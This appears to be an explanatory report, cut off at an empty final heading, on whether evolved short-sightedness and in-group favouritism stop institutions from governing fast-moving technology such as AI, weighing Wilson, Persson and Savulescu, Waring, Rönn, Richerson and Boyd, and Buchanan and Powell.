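# Do Evolved Cognitive Limits Prevent Institutions from Governing Fast-Moving Technology?

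## The claim and the terms it uses

The American biologist Edward O. Wilson (1929–2021) remarked in 2009 that humanity has Paleolithic emotions, medieval institutions and godlike technology. Writers on technology quote the line as shorthand for a broader claim, the mismatch argument. It holds that natural selection fitted human minds to life in small foraging groups, and that people with such minds are too short-sighted and too loyal to their own group to govern modern technology through the institutions they build. Wilson had environmental damage in mind, and others have since applied the argument to artificial intelligence (AI). If the argument is right, better laws and better-run agencies may do little good, because the problem lies in the people who write the laws and staff the agencies.

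### Wilson's remark and its setting

Wilson made the remark on 9 September 2009 in Sanders Theatre at Harvard, during a public conversation with James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA. The Harvard Museum of Natural History, in *Looking Back, Looking Forward* (2009), had announced an evening about the two men's careers and the challenges ahead for biology, moderated by the radio journalist Robert Krulwich. The student newspaper, the *Harvard Crimson*, reported on the event the next day. According to Whitney, in *Scientists Recount Their Shared Pasts*, Wilson made the remark as the discussion closed, when he turned to climate change and the loss of biodiversity and warned of "a point of crisis in the coming decades".

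The best-known wording is slightly different and follows a lead-in. In the passage that the quotation site Quotewise reproduces, Krulwich asks whether we will solve the crises of the next hundred years. "Yes, if we are honest and smart," Wilson answers, before going on to the emotions, the institutions and the technology. He adds that people will stand on very thin ground until they can say rationally where they come from, who they are and where they are going. The remark was therefore part of a conditional yes, which people who quote it tend to leave out. Clark (2024), in *My favourite AI quote*, starts at "The real problem of humanity" and concludes that human beings are "cognitively capped", a much gloomier view than the one Wilson gave Krulwich.

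Wilson repeated the line for years, usually while expressing some hope. In Slate's *Altruism and the New Enlightenment* (2012), an interviewer asked whether anything could counter our tribal instincts, and Wilson proposed that people become more honest and more fully aware of themselves. A review of *The Social Conquest of Earth* (2012) in the Washington Independent Review of Books quotes the book's version of the line, which includes "Stone Age emotions" and a "Star Wars civilization". Asked about the same book in Lundborg's interview, *Wilson says selfish people, altruistic groups win*, Wilson denied being much of a pessimist about human conflict and said people can reason and reach agreements "even though we still dislike each other".

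The reasoning behind the line appeared earlier, in *Is Humanity Suicidal?* (Wilson, 1993), an essay for the *New York Times Magazine*. The essay described a "juggernaut theory of human nature", which holds that genes make people so selfish that a sense of global responsibility will come too late. According to this theory, people put themselves first, their family second, their tribe third and everyone else a distant fourth, and they plan ahead for one or two generations at most. The essay attributes this short horizon to natural selection. For nearly all of the two million years that the genus *Homo* has existed, people lived in small bands, and life was precarious and short. Those who attended to the near future and had children early left more descendants than those who worried about remote dangers. Disasters that struck once in several centuries faded into myth. Then population and technology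 began to grow exponentially, and global crises began to develop within a single lifetime.

Wilson laid out this case but rejected its conclusion. He argued that humanity is not suicidal and has enough intelligence and time to avoid an environmental catastrophe that would threaten civilization. He predicted that eliminating CFCs would mostly restore the ozone layer they were destroying, but he considered greenhouse gases far harder to control and saw no way to manage the millions of species in living ecosystems. Human nature alone cannot explain these differences in difficulty, because it is the same for all three problems.

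The essay offers a plausible story about selection but no measurements of how far ahead people look. Its figures are also loose, with "a few years" and "one or two generations" in the same sentence. Even a few years of foresight would be enough for a technology that changes from month to month. Someone who looks five years ahead may well miss a slow extinction, but ought to foresee trouble from software due next spring. Wilson's reasoning therefore does not apply to AI without a further argument, most obviously one about speed.

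### Evolutionary mismatch and the two traits

Evolutionary mismatch occurs when a trait that helped our ancestors in their environment works badly in ours. The standard example is the appetite for sugar, which *The evolutionary mismatch hypothesis* (Li, Van Vugt and Colarelli, 2018) describes as a rule to prefer and eat whatever tastes sweetest. The sweetest foods available to foragers were things like fruit, yams and honey, so the rule brought them calories and nutrients. People still follow the rule, but the sweetest things within reach are now soda and candy, so they get too many calories, too little nutrition and illnesses such as diabetes.

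Researchers disagree about the exact definition of mismatch. Manus (2018), in *Evolutionary mismatch*, defines it as once-adaptive gene variants losing their advantage in a new environment. *A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch* uses a stricter definition, under which the environment must impair a trait's ability to produce the effect for which selection preserved it. That paper opens with the complaint that scientists have generally worked without a clear definition. The word "badly" also needs a standard. Li and colleagues distinguish reproduction from well-being, since contraception lowers the number of children people have while giving them what they want. For questions of governance, the sensible standard is people's interests and values, not how many descendants they have.

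To establish that a modern problem is a mismatch, Li and colleagues ask a researcher to state what the mechanism behind it evolved to do, which rule it follows, and what inputs and outputs it originally had. The researcher must then show that the inputs have changed since ancestral times, or that the outputs now have different consequences. Many unpleasant experiences fail this test. Yong, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition*, point out that anxiety in the face of a threat, or stress in a contest, can be a healthy system working normally.

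The mismatch argument works only if two traits pass the test. The first is a short time horizon. Economists and psychologists measure it as temporal discounting, valuing a reward or harm less the later it comes. Someone who takes $100 today over $150 in a year discounts steeply. The second is in-group favouritism, treating members of one's own group better than outsiders. This is the measurable core of what people loosely call tribalism, and an experimenter can measure it by asking someone to divide money between a fellow member and an outsider.

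For both traits, the more promising argument is that their consequences have changed. A forager who didn't care about the next century could do it very little harm, but a legislature that doesn't care can leave it a hotter climate. Li and colleagues make a similar point about conservation, arguing that carelessly using up local resources did little damage while populations were small, pollution was low and people could move on.

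Even the original function of group loyalty is uncertain. Wilson told Slate that such intense instincts could have arisen only through competition between tribes. Yong and colleagues attribute part of the same behaviour to disease, because strangers were more likely to carry unfamiliar germs and wariness of them protected health. If the root is rivalry between groups, a common goal or opponent might extend loyalty to more people, whereas a fear of infection would more plausibly fade with familiarity.

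Yong and colleagues also describe evolved mechanisms as "if–then" rules, which take a cue from the surroundings and produce a feeling or an action. On this view, an evolved tendency can still vary widely with circumstances. They note, for example, that people who feel insecure often put individual or local survival ahead of wider cooperation. An institution that made people more secure might then increase cooperation without changing their nature.

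### Institutions and governance

An institution is a lasting set of rules, roles and sanctions that governs how people act together. A village irrigation scheme is an institution if it sets turns for taking water, has someone watch the channel and fines cheats. So is a central bank, or a treaty with reporting duties and penalties. A campaign promise is not an institution, because no rule or sanction enforces it after the election.

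Wilson's own examples of "medieval institutions" were narrower. In *What Is Human Nature?*, a talk to promote a later book, he described them as things "like banks and religions". Neither has the job of controlling a technology. Many of the bodies with that job are recent, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, which governments set up in 1957 and which inspects civilian nuclear sites. The word "medieval" therefore does very little to show whether today's institutions can control technology.

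Governing a technology means setting limits on how people develop and use it and making those limits hold. Someone has to notice a harm, the parties concerned have to agree on a rule, someone has to check that people obey it, and the rule has to change when the technology does. Legislation is one part of this, but an unenforced statute does not govern a technology. Industry standards, insurers' conditions and professional codes can do some of this without a statute. Governance is good when it keeps serious harm within limits that the people affected could accept, while keeping most of the technology's benefits. A total ban on electricity would prevent electrocution but would fail this test because it would sacrifice the benefits. In this report, a technology is fast-moving if it changes substantially in the time lawmakers need to write or amend a rule about it.

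### Three readings of "prevent"

The claim that evolved limits prevent good governance is ambiguous because "prevent" can have three senses. A sweet tooth, for example, might make a healthy diet impossible, make it harder to keep to, or only determine what a workable diet looks like, perhaps one that involves keeping no biscuits at home. Different evidence would count against the claim in each sense.

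The impossibility reading is that people with our short horizons and group loyalties cannot govern a powerful technology well, whatever institutions they build. Few writers say this outright, but a New Statesman profile of Wilson comes close when it describes his belief that humanity can act collectively to solve the environmental crisis as "a faith supported by nothing in human history". A single success would be enough to refute so strong a claim, provided it met two conditions. It must have required people to give something up now for a later benefit, or for the benefit of outsiders, because a rule that already suited everyone's immediate interest would test neither trait. It must also have outlived the tenure of the people who created it. No number of failures could prove the reading, because institutions can fail for reasons unrelated to evolution.

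A defender can narrow the claim to say that governance is impossible when the technology moves fast. Successes with slow-moving problems would then no longer count against it. But human nature is the same in the slow cases and the fast ones, so if people succeed in the slow cases and fail in the fast ones, speed must explain much of the failure.

The cost reading is the more modest claim that evolved limits make good governance slower and more expensive. Wilson's "yes, if" is consistent with it. A single success does not refute it, since the success may have come a decade late and at twice the necessary expense. It would be strong evidence against the cost reading if impatient electorates or officials acted no later than patient ones on similar problems, and if strongly partisan groups reached agreements at no greater expense than others. Such comparisons are hard to make well because every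 human population has the two traits, so researchers can compare only degrees of them. A five-year delay may be tolerable with a pollutant that builds up over a century. But when a technology turns over every year, a rule that arrives five years late may apply to products nobody uses any more, which is much the same as being unable to govern the technology at all.

On the design reading, good governance is possible despite evolved limits, which only shape the form it must take. Institutions last if they work with human tendencies, for instance by attaching a near-term reward to a distant goal. Li and colleagues lean this way when they argue that policies which ignore evolved mechanisms can be useless or harmful, and that understanding mismatch could lead to better ones. Wilson's agreements between people who continue to dislike each other also fit this reading. It would be undermined if institutions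 that ignored such tendencies lasted just as long as those that took account of them. The test is too easy if features are picked out afterwards, because an ingenious reader can find something suited to human nature in almost any institution that has survived. In a fair test, researchers would name the features in advance and consider whether perfectly patient and impartial people would have needed them too, in which case evolved psychology did not shape them.

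The cost and design readings can both be true, but neither is compatible with the impossibility reading. All three concern evolved psychology, which is only one possible explanation for why institutions fail to govern a technology. The psychological explanation, which the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu have defended at book length, is that voters, officials and citizens by nature care too little about the distant future and about outsiders. The incentive explanation is that each party gains by not cooperating, although all would be better off if all cooperated (a collective action problem), so even far-sighted and fair-minded people would fail. The speed explanation is that technology changes faster than the law that governs it (the pacing problem), whatever the lawmakers' psychology or incentives.

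## The case that evolved psychology is the obstacle

Wilson laid out the mismatch argument and then rejected its conclusion. Savulescu and Persson come close to accepting it in *Unfit for the Future* (2012). They think moral education and social reform alone are unlikely to change people quickly enough to avert disaster, so they want scientists to look for biomedical ways of improving human morals. Other writers have since attributed the problem to competition between groups, companies and states rather than to the individual brain. Examples of generous or far-sighted individuals do little to rebut that version of the argument, but that version also depends less on psychology.

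### Small-group morals and large-scale harm

The case starts with the claim that it is easier to harm than to benefit, which would be true whatever kind of minds people had. Persson and Savulescu (2011) defend it in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* against the philosopher John Harris, who had called it "manifestly absurd". Most drivers in a town could kill several people today by steering into a crowd, but very few will get the chance to save as many. Persson and Savulescu compare a life to a house of cards, which falls when one card is removed and stands only while nearly all the cards are in place. Harris's counterexample was smallpox vaccination, which may in the long run save more people than the disease killed. Persson and Savulescu reply that eradication took ten years of work in every country, while spreading a disease on purpose is quicker and takes less medical knowledge.

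Science has increased people's power to help and to harm, but Persson and Savulescu think the power to harm has grown faster. A nuclear superpower could now make worthwhile life on Earth impossible for ever, which they call Ultimate Harm. Nobody can do an equal and opposite good, since nobody can guarantee worthwhile life for ever. In 2011 they expected biological weapons, nanotechnology, artificial intelligence and cyberterrorism to put such power within reach of perhaps millions of people, a few of whom would want to use it. Yet they also mention that pilots, doctors and chefs have power over hundreds of lives, and that laws and security measures discourage them from abusing it. People with ordinary evolved minds wrote those laws, so although the ease of doing harm is a reason to control dangerous technology, it doesn't settle whether people can build the controls.

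Savulescu and Persson (2012), in *Unfit for the future*, a magazine article drawn from their book, argue that human morality developed in groups of no more than about 150 people with simple tools. In a group that size, a rule against hurting fellow members gave people most of the protection they needed. People with this morality fear a loss more than they value an equal gain, discount the distant future, and sympathise with a few people who are close or similar to them while mistrusting strangers. They also feel much more responsible for what they personally cause than for what they fail to prevent or what a large group does together.

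Persson and Savulescu (2017), in *Moral Hard-Wiring and Moral Enhancement*, add more traits to the list. We can feel as much sympathy for one suffering person in front of us as for a multitude, and we feel very little for people we know only as statistics. We repay favours and punish cheats, and we feel entitled to keep what we own even when others need it far more. They call such traits hard-wired, meaning that the traits have a genetic basis and appear in normal social conditions. That definition is fairly weak, since a trait can appear everywhere and still vary a great deal in strength. But they also describe several of these traits as hard to change through upbringing and largely immune to rational persuasion, and their argument depends on that stronger claim.

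They offer two reasons to believe that the bias towards the near future exists. The bias affects decisions about our own later lives, so hostility to outsiders can't be the cause. It also survives reflection, since someone convinced that a postponed pain matters just as much as an immediate one still feels that it matters less. The second reason rests on introspection, though, and like Wilson they offer no measurement of how steeply people discount the future or whether the rate changes with circumstances.

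Climate change is the main example of how these dispositions lead to political failure. Savulescu and Persson start with herdsmen who share a pasture. If one of them grazes fewer cattle and the others don't, their cattle eat the grass he has saved and he gains no security, so cutting back makes sense for him only if he trusts enough of the others to do the same. They argue that cooperation is harder among billions of polluters. People trust strangers less, free-riders are harder to spot, and no one's emissions do noticeable damage, so shame and guilt lose their force. Most of the harm will come late in the century and fall on poor countries. Voters would have to accept tough laws for people they will never meet, and a politician who proposed such laws would probably not be re-elected. Savulescu and Persson conclude that democracy is likely to fail. The jury theorem is a standard argument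 for majority rule, but they use it to argue that a large electorate with a shared bias will almost certainly choose wrongly.

Much of this is a collective action problem. The herdsmen know that overgrazing will ruin them, but they can't be sure that the others will hold back. Psychology affects whether they trust one another, and the authors expect trust to weaken as groups grow. The authors also blame powerful business interests and control of the media, but they don't estimate how much of the failure each cause explains. *Book review*, on Kaj Sotala's website, praises the account of international coordination, and of why rational self-interest can't secure it, as the best part of the book. That account would hold even if people were more patient than the authors believe.

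### Moral bioenhancement

Moral bioenhancement means strengthening people's motivation to act morally by biological means, such as drugs, genetic selection or engineering, or devices that act on the brain. Persson and Savulescu would use it alongside moral education, mainly to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice. They believe both traits have a biological basis, partly because identical twins resemble each other in them.

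The proposal is much less developed than the diagnosis. According to the same review, only one chapter of the book deals with enhancement itself, and it contains few concrete methods. In 2017 Persson and Savulescu wrote that existing drugs such as oxytocin would not make people care more equally about those near and far. They thought future treatments might strengthen altruism but foresaw none that would make it less partial. This is a weakness in the proposal, because they blame partiality for much of the problem. A treatment that made parents more loving might well make them more devoted to their own children. More recently, *Moral enhancement and cheapened achievement* considers psychedelics, virtual reality and "Socratic AI" as voluntary aids to moral improvement that leave people room to think about their reasons.

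Another objection, reported in *Psychedelics as moral bioenhancers*, is that people disagree about right and wrong, so no one can say what an enhanced person should be like. Persson and Savulescu largely avoid this problem by aiming to strengthen people's motivation to do what they already think is just and beneficial. But a fanatic also thinks his cause is just, and a stronger motive would make him more dangerous. Persson and Savulescu accept that people will have to settle serious moral disagreements by rational reflection, which no drug replaces.

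Savulescu and Persson themselves raise the objection that enhancement would come too late. The weapons already exist, the climate is already changing, and thousands of years of moral teaching since the Buddha, Confucius and Socrates have left people without the ethics they need. They don't dispute any of this. They claim only that enhancement is possible in theory, so humans are not biologically doomed, and that we should do what we can. In their reply to Harris, they say the work could take "quite possibly too much time". This is a major concession when the technology moves fast, because genetic selection, for example, could affect decisions only once the selected children had grown up and taken office.

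Another objection is that the people who develop and administer the treatment would have the same flaws it is meant to correct. Savulescu and Persson call this the bootstrapping problem and grant that abuse, misuse and a lack of funding are real risks. They answer that scientific progress may supply the means of improvement, and that the situation is desperate enough to justify looking for them. That is a fair reason to fund research, but it doesn't explain how unenhanced governments would run a worldwide programme fairly for decades. A world that could do so would already have much of the patience and cooperation the treatment is meant to create. In 2017 they conceded that worldwide treatment looks utopian, but replied that worldwide institutional reform does too. If so, neither remedy looks more feasible than the other, and neither has been shown to be necessary.

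They claim more for moral enhancement in general than for the biomedical kind. In their 2012 article, they call moral enhancement necessary for any way out of the predicament, but allow that biomedical means may work no better than education or social reform. Their 2017 paper replies to Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell, who put more faith in institutions. In it they describe a "cautious" proposal in which biomedical enhancement is likely to be one indispensable means among several, and admit that effective treatments for many of the traits may never exist. Even this version leans towards the impossibility reading, because people cannot succeed without an indispensable means. The reply also grants that institutions can make people behave better, but points out that voters must first elect politicians who propose such institutions. Its main objections are that Buchanan and Powell underestimate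 how many moral traits are hard-wired and overstate how much the proposal relies on biology.

Persson and Savulescu (2024), in *On the prospects of longtermism*, apply the argument to the far future. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. The philosopher William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future*, gives a reason for optimism: people sometimes do good for its own sake but rarely do evil for its own sake. Persson and Savulescu accept this but still expect great harm, because people also cause harm as a means to something else, as a side-effect or by mistake. A government could start a nuclear war to gain power without wanting anyone to suffer. They also doubt that longtermism will "lock in", or become established enough to last for a very long time. It would first have to become a leading ideal around the world, and few people are moved by concern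 for unknown future people. Even MacAskill, they note, took a long time to accept it. They again call moral enhancement, including biomedical enhancement, necessary for safeguarding the future.

This version doesn't require anyone to intend harm, so it fits industrial accidents and careless product launches better than the earlier discussion of terrorists. But it weakens the link to morality. Impartial people make mistakes too, and better testing might prevent more of them than better motives would. Persson and Savulescu partly acknowledge this when they add that people may also need cognitive enhancement to predict the effects of their actions.

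Robert Wright asks for much less in a recent book on AI. *The God Test*, an Executive Functions interview with Wright about the book, summarises his argument as a call for "a modest moral upgrade across society", including efforts by individuals to restrain the biases and tribal instincts that hinder cooperation between countries.

### Only one planet

In *Characteristic processes of human evolution caused the Anthropocene*, Waring, Wood and Szathmáry (2024) base a bleak conclusion on cultural group selection rather than on how individual brains weigh the future. In cultural group selection, groups with useful shared practices grow, spread or attract imitators, while other groups shrink or change. One of the paper's examples is the lobster gangs of Maine, where fierce competition between gangs seems to have led the members of each gang to cooperate more closely. Waring and his colleagues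 argue that, over the long run, groups that cooperated well could exploit more of their environment, which allowed them to grow and then to exploit still more. They estimate that human groups have grown by eight orders of magnitude over the course of human evolution.

They combine four observations:

1. Over the very long term, human evolution works mainly through cultural change in competing groups, so it requires many groups.
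2. Looking after a whole planet requires laws and technical systems on a global scale, including ways to enforce cooperation between societies.
3. Rules for managing a resource tend to appear only after a society has grown to the scale of the resource. Strong fines for pollution, for example, are more common within nations than between them.
4. Groups that compete within a shared environment tend to develop better ways of extracting resources and outdoing one another, which limits what they will do together to protect it.

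There is only one Earth, and the groups on it are competing with each other. Waring and colleagues call this the population structure problem. If there were a thousand inhabited Earths, each with a single world society, some would ruin their atmosphere and collapse, others would find rules that worked, and the good rules would spread. Selection could then produce sound planetary management, just as competition between villages could improve irrigation. Waring told the interviewer in Nautilus' *Evolution Led Humans into a Trap* (2024) that it would really help if we could look at Mars and see what a terrible job it had made of its atmosphere. Humans usually need several attempts to solve a large environmental problem, but with only one Earth they have to succeed on the first.

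Waring and colleagues sketch two possible futures. On path A, societies cooperate more and more, and global systems for protecting the environment grow from the bottom up. They want this path but think evolution works against it, because selection between groups disfavours helping rival groups and because there is no population of world societies in which good global rules could accumulate. On path B, societies compete harder for resources, the most aggressive ones gain ground, and their success forces others to become more aggressive. That could end in ecological collapse or war and, in the very distant future, extinction. They say there isn't yet enough evidence to judge how realistic path B is.

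Their reasoning shows why trial and error among planets can't supply global rules, but people can also write rules on purpose. Although there is only one atmosphere, there are many treaties, and negotiators can copy clauses that worked and drop those that failed. Countries can also try out a carbon tax at home before others adopt it. None of this tests a complete system of world governance, but it gives the "first attempt" more experience to draw on than the comparison with Mars implies.

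Waring and colleagues concede much of this. They write that models of how groups evolve sustainable practices leave out complex thought and foresight, so people may solve collective problems more readily than the models predict. They also don't think humanity has to become a single superorganism to deal with climate change, and they list the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer and the Paris Agreement among global environmental arrangements that have already emerged. They place their hopes in innovation, planning and deliberate collective action. In the University of Maine's *Evolution might stop humans from solving climate change, says new study*, Waring says that "we have to swim upstream", which implies that progress is slow but possible.

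The part of their argument most relevant to technology may be about speed. They count about 200 nations, with a generation time of roughly 250 years, and an estimated 300 million companies that last less than 20 years on average, so they expect companies to adapt far faster than governments. As evidence that selection favours pollution, they show that among large corporations, those with more revenue emit more carbon. But bigger companies usually have both higher revenue and higher emissions, so the correlation is little evidence that dirty companies outcompete clean ones of the same size.

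Søgaard Jørgensen, Jansen and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of the polycrisis*, add that global cooperation is likely to be less stable than cooperation at lower levels because humanity as a whole has no out-group to compete against. They name 14 "traps", practices that began as useful adaptations and may end up harming people on a global scale. These include short-termism, division between countries, and reliance on AI and robots that become misaligned with human needs. They developed the list through questionnaires and workshops at a research centre in Stockholm, and present it as a first step. The list shows what a group of sustainability researchers considers dangerous, but it doesn't measure how strong the underlying evolutionary forces are.

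### Selection among companies and states

Kristian Rönn's *The Darwinian Trap* (2024) argues that selection also acts on companies, countries and even ideas, because they differ from one another, pass on their features and do better or worse because of them. Rönn uses the term "Darwinian demon" for a selection pressure that rewards short-sighted behaviour and leaves almost everyone worse off over time. The collapse of the Grand Banks cod fishery is an example. Any crew that kept to a quota while others overfished lost income and saved few fish, so each crew did best by overfishing, even though this ruined the fishery for all of them.

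Rönn sees the same pattern in AI. The United States and China are racing towards superintelligence, and neither believes it can safely stop. Getting AI systems to act in line with human values, known as technical alignment, would not be enough, because companies, armies and politicians might still prefer systems that served their own interests. Rönn illustrates this with a 2016 survey in *Science* about self-driving cars. Most people approved of cars that would protect everyone on the road, even if the driver was harmed as a result, but they were much less likely to buy one. Countries could also attract AI companies by dropping safety rules, much as tax havens attract money.

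This is largely an argument about incentives. Cod captains could still overfish even if they were all perfectly patient. Each would want there to be fish in ten years, but a captain who holds back alone mostly leaves more for the rest. Patience helps when the same few captains meet every season and can see each other's catch, because each then has future cooperation to lose. It helps much less when there are hundreds of boats and no one knows what the others are catching.

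The usual account uses incentives to explain why a particular company cuts corners, but selection can also affect which companies survive. Those that cut corners may be the ones still in business, even if nobody planned it, because the careful ones lost customers or investors. A few conscientious directors would then make little difference to the industry. This depends on careful companies losing, which courts, insurers and customers can change.

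Rönn also traces nationalism and the reluctance to give up immediate benefits to inborn tendencies, and so combines two processes that call for different remedies. Parliaments cannot change the brains that natural selection shaped over hundreds of thousands of years, but they can use fines or liability rules to change the terms on which competition now selects among companies. Rönn's proposals mostly change those terms. They rely on global supply chains and reputation to reward cooperation and, if they work, would do so without changing human psychology.

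### What has to be true

The case that evolved psychology is the main obstacle depends on several factual claims, none of which follows simply from our ancestors having lived in small groups:

- Short horizons are a stable feature of people. Temporal discounting would have to stay steep even when people are secure, well informed and used to planning.
- In-group favouritism prevents agreements between groups. A preference for one's own side is not enough, since people trade and sign treaties with others they dislike.
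- Governments reproduce the impatience and partiality of voters, and do not filter them out through courts, expert agencies or long terms of office.
- Competition between groups is strong enough to defeat foresight and deliberate design. Waring and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for cultural group selection consists largely of case studies, with few quantitative ones.
- Rules that require a sacrifice for the future or for outsiders rarely survive among people whose moral psychology no one has altered.
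- Psychology makes a difference of its own. Given the same incentives and the same time to act, more patient and impartial people would have to govern technology markedly better than we do.

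## The case that institutions and incentives matter more

Some critics of the mismatch argument accept that people have instincts suited to small groups, but argue that institutions have used those instincts in large societies for thousands of years. Others argue that even patient and fair-minded people would fail, because the situation rewards whoever breaks the agreement. Both groups expect better rules to help without any change in human nature. The first group wants institutions that win loyalty and feel fair, while the second wants rules that catch cheats quickly and make cheating unprofitable.

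### Instincts for living in tribes

*Institutional Evolution in the Holocene* (Richerson and Boyd, 2001) starts with the puzzle of why people cooperate with strangers. The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed that natural selection favours helping a relative only if the benefit to the relative, divided by the cost to the helper, exceeds 1/r, where r measures how closely the two are related. For full siblings r is one half, so the benefit must be more than twice the cost. For strangers r is close to zero, so no ordinary benefit is large enough. The rule predicts the behaviour of most animals quite well, but it doesn't explain why people routinely cooperate with strangers.

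Richerson and Boyd's explanation, the tribal social instincts hypothesis, combines culture and genes. People tend to copy the majority around them and to punish those who break the group's norms. These habits keep neighbouring groups different even when people move between them, so competition can favour the groups with more cooperative customs. Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2002), in *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation*, give the example of the Nuer and the Dinka, two cattle-keeping peoples of southern Sudan. Nuer marriage customs helped hold together larger tribes, which could field larger fighting forces, and the Nuer expanded rapidly into Dinka territory in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Many defeated Dinka joined Nuer tribes, so the Nuer way of life could spread without the Nuer replacing the Dinka population.

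Living in cooperative groups then changed which genes natural selection favoured. People who couldn't control their aggression risked exile, and people who embarrassed their families had trouble finding mates. Richerson and Boyd argue that over at least 2,000 generations this favoured loyalty to groups with a shared dress or dialect, and a willingness to punish rule-breakers. These tribal instincts were added to older instincts to help kin and partners who return favours, and the two sets often conflict.

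Richerson and Boyd compare the tribal instincts to the innate principles that some linguists think underlie all languages. Every child is ready to learn a language, and its surroundings determine which one. Likewise, people are ready to belong to a tribe, but their culture teaches them who its members are and how to treat everyone else. In-group favouritism could therefore be universal even if the group can be a clan, a regiment or a nation of 300 million.

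Many biologists reject the part of this account that relies on selection between groups. Richerson and colleagues call their own emphasis on it controversial and admit that archaeology permits only weak conclusions about how people organised themselves in the last ice age. They consider the most plausible alternative to be indirect reciprocity, in which people help those with a reputation for helping others. Waring and his colleagues also draw a bleak conclusion about the planet from much the same process of competition between cultures. Richerson and Boyd's claims about the last 5,000 years are more useful for questions of governance and depend less on how the instincts arose.

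### Four work-arounds

Farming began about 11,500 years ago and complex societies about 5,000 years ago. Richerson and colleagues think genes have changed too little since then to matter, so people entered large, unequal societies with instincts that made them resent inequality and taking orders. Richerson and Boyd use the term "work-around" for an institutional device that uses or restrains evolved social tendencies so that large societies can function. They describe four: coercive dominance, segmentary hierarchy, symbolic systems and legitimate institutions.

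Coercive dominance is command backed by force. A conquering army can become a ruling class, especially over farmers, who often can't flee. Peaceful societies need some coercion too, because private revenge is an inefficient way to enforce rules among millions of people. But those who control the force can use it for their own benefit, so someone must keep them in check. Force alone also tends to fail eventually, because rulers must cooperate among themselves to control everyone else, and people who feel unjustly treated rebel. Richerson and Boyd point out that Rome had a sophisticated legal system as well as legions, and that China had Confucian institutions.

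In a segmentary hierarchy, a large organisation consists of small units nested inside bigger ones. A colonel deals mainly with a few officers at the next level down, and each of them deals with a few more, so everyone has a leader they know personally, as in a foraging band. In Polynesia, chiefs inherited their offices according to their place in a ranked family tree. These hierarchies have familiar problems, and Richerson and Boyd mention brutal sergeants, incompetent colonels and vainglorious generals. Junior leaders with wide discretion may pursue their own aims, but those with little look powerless to their followers. Class barriers can also stop natural leaders from rising.

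Shared symbols make strangers feel like members of one tribe. Soldiers wear the same uniform and badge, and their group feeling is often strongest in units of 1,000 to 10,000. Richerson and colleagues borrow the political scientist Benedict Anderson's argument that newspapers did something similar for nations, because people reading the same papers could feel part of a community with readers they would never meet. But loyalty to a smaller group can defeat the larger group's purpose. Military units have arranged informal truces with the enemy, armies have seized power from weak civilian governments, and ethnic loyalties wrecked Yugoslavia. In Siena, city wards with their own colours and animal emblems compete in a horse race called the Palio. Their rivalry is now mostly harmless, but Richerson and colleagues find it easy to imagine the same wards fighting with swords in the Middle Ages.

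Legitimate institutions are laws and customs that most people consider tolerably fair. In a small egalitarian band, members have a say in decisions and can make their leaders behave. Elections, local party branches and accessible courts can roughly reproduce this for millions of people. People who trust their institutions comply without much policing, but nobody can create that trust on demand. Richerson and colleagues take the halting spread of democracy as evidence that adopting a constitution isn't enough, and even the best democracies are vulnerable to special interests.

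Richerson and Boyd tested the work-around idea on the armies of the Second World War, because war demands extreme sacrifices for the group. According to military analysts they cite, 100 German soldiers were as effective as about 120 British or American soldiers or 200 Soviet ones, after allowing for differences in numbers, supplies and air power. The German army recruited its divisions by region, so the men shared a dialect, and those who trained together fought together. Officers kept close to their men and set objectives without dictating how to reach them. The army also awarded medals promptly and often gave soldiers leave to help families whose homes had been bombed. Richerson and Boyd conclude that the army fought well partly because it resembled a tribe.

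The comparison is suggestive, but these armies also differed in doctrine, training and experience, and four cases are too few to separate the causes. Competent officers and regular post might help soldiers whatever their psychology. The example also shows that a work-around can serve any purpose, in this case a war of conquest and genocide, so an institution that holds people together very well can still govern badly.

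Speed is another difficulty. Richerson and colleagues write that for most of history, institutions changed so slowly that individuals could barely notice. Richerson and Boyd call work-arounds awkward compromises that are hard to achieve and easy to lose. When a technology changes within a year, a society has no time for centuries of trial and error. Richerson and colleagues hope people will learn from evolutionary theory how to speed up institutional change enough to keep pace with technology, but the older work-arounds are no evidence that anyone can do this.

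### Evolutionary origins and present causes

In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), Buchanan and Powell argue that how human morality evolved doesn't show that it is fixed, because present causes "screen off" evolutionary origins. A present fact screens off a past one if, once you know the present fact, knowing the past one doesn't help you answer your question. For example, knowing who built a bridge can help you judge whether it will bear a lorry, but not if engineers have just measured the strength of every beam. Similarly, how far patience or loyalty can change depends on the genes, upbringing and circumstances that shape people now. If psychologists fully understood those causes, knowing how the traits evolved wouldn't help them work out how far the traits can change.

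Psychologists are a long way from that, as Buchanan and Powell accept. Where present causes are poorly understood, evolutionary history is evidence about them, just as a builder's reputation is evidence about an untested bridge. Wilson's account of short-lived foragers therefore still has some value, but a direct measurement of how much temporal discounting varies with circumstances should count for more.

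Buchanan and Powell also argue that a trait's evolutionary history is poor evidence that it is fixed. Whether selection favoured a trait, whether everyone has it, whether it is genetic and whether it resists change are four separate questions. Some genetic diseases develop in almost any environment, although selection never favoured them, and some culturally learned habits are very hard to change. Some adaptations are flexible because flexibility was useful. Certain water fleas, for example, grow protective armour only if they detect chemical traces of predators while developing.

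Buchanan and Powell think exclusionary morality, which gives outsiders little or no moral standing, resembles the flea's armour in that people develop it when they grow up with signs of infectious disease, scarcity or hostile outsiders. Foragers were safer being too suspicious, because trusting a dangerous stranger could be fatal, while avoiding a friendly one only meant missing a chance to cooperate. In secure and prosperous conditions, people can extend moral concern much further. They cite Britain, which abolished the slave trade and later slavery in its empire, even though doing so was costly. They recommend public health programmes, economic security, the rule of law and peaceful ways of settling disputes, which would remove cues of threat without altering anyone's biology.

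Buchanan and Powell describe how leaders can produce an exclusionary response without a real threat, by persuading people that outsiders are dangerous. A manual for schoolteachers in Nazi Germany told them to teach the Golden Rule but to make clear that it applied only to "racial comrades". Groups can also frighten each other by accident. One side takes defensive measures, the other mistakes them for aggression and responds in kind, and fear that began as a mistake becomes justified.

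Unlike a fixed level of tribalism, the account explains why the same population can be generous in one decade and brutal in another. The historical evidence for it is harder to interpret, because safe and healthy societies usually have better schools and courts too. Buchanan and Powell also point out that developed democracies almost never fight each other, but acknowledge that researchers disagree about why.

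### The defenders' best answer

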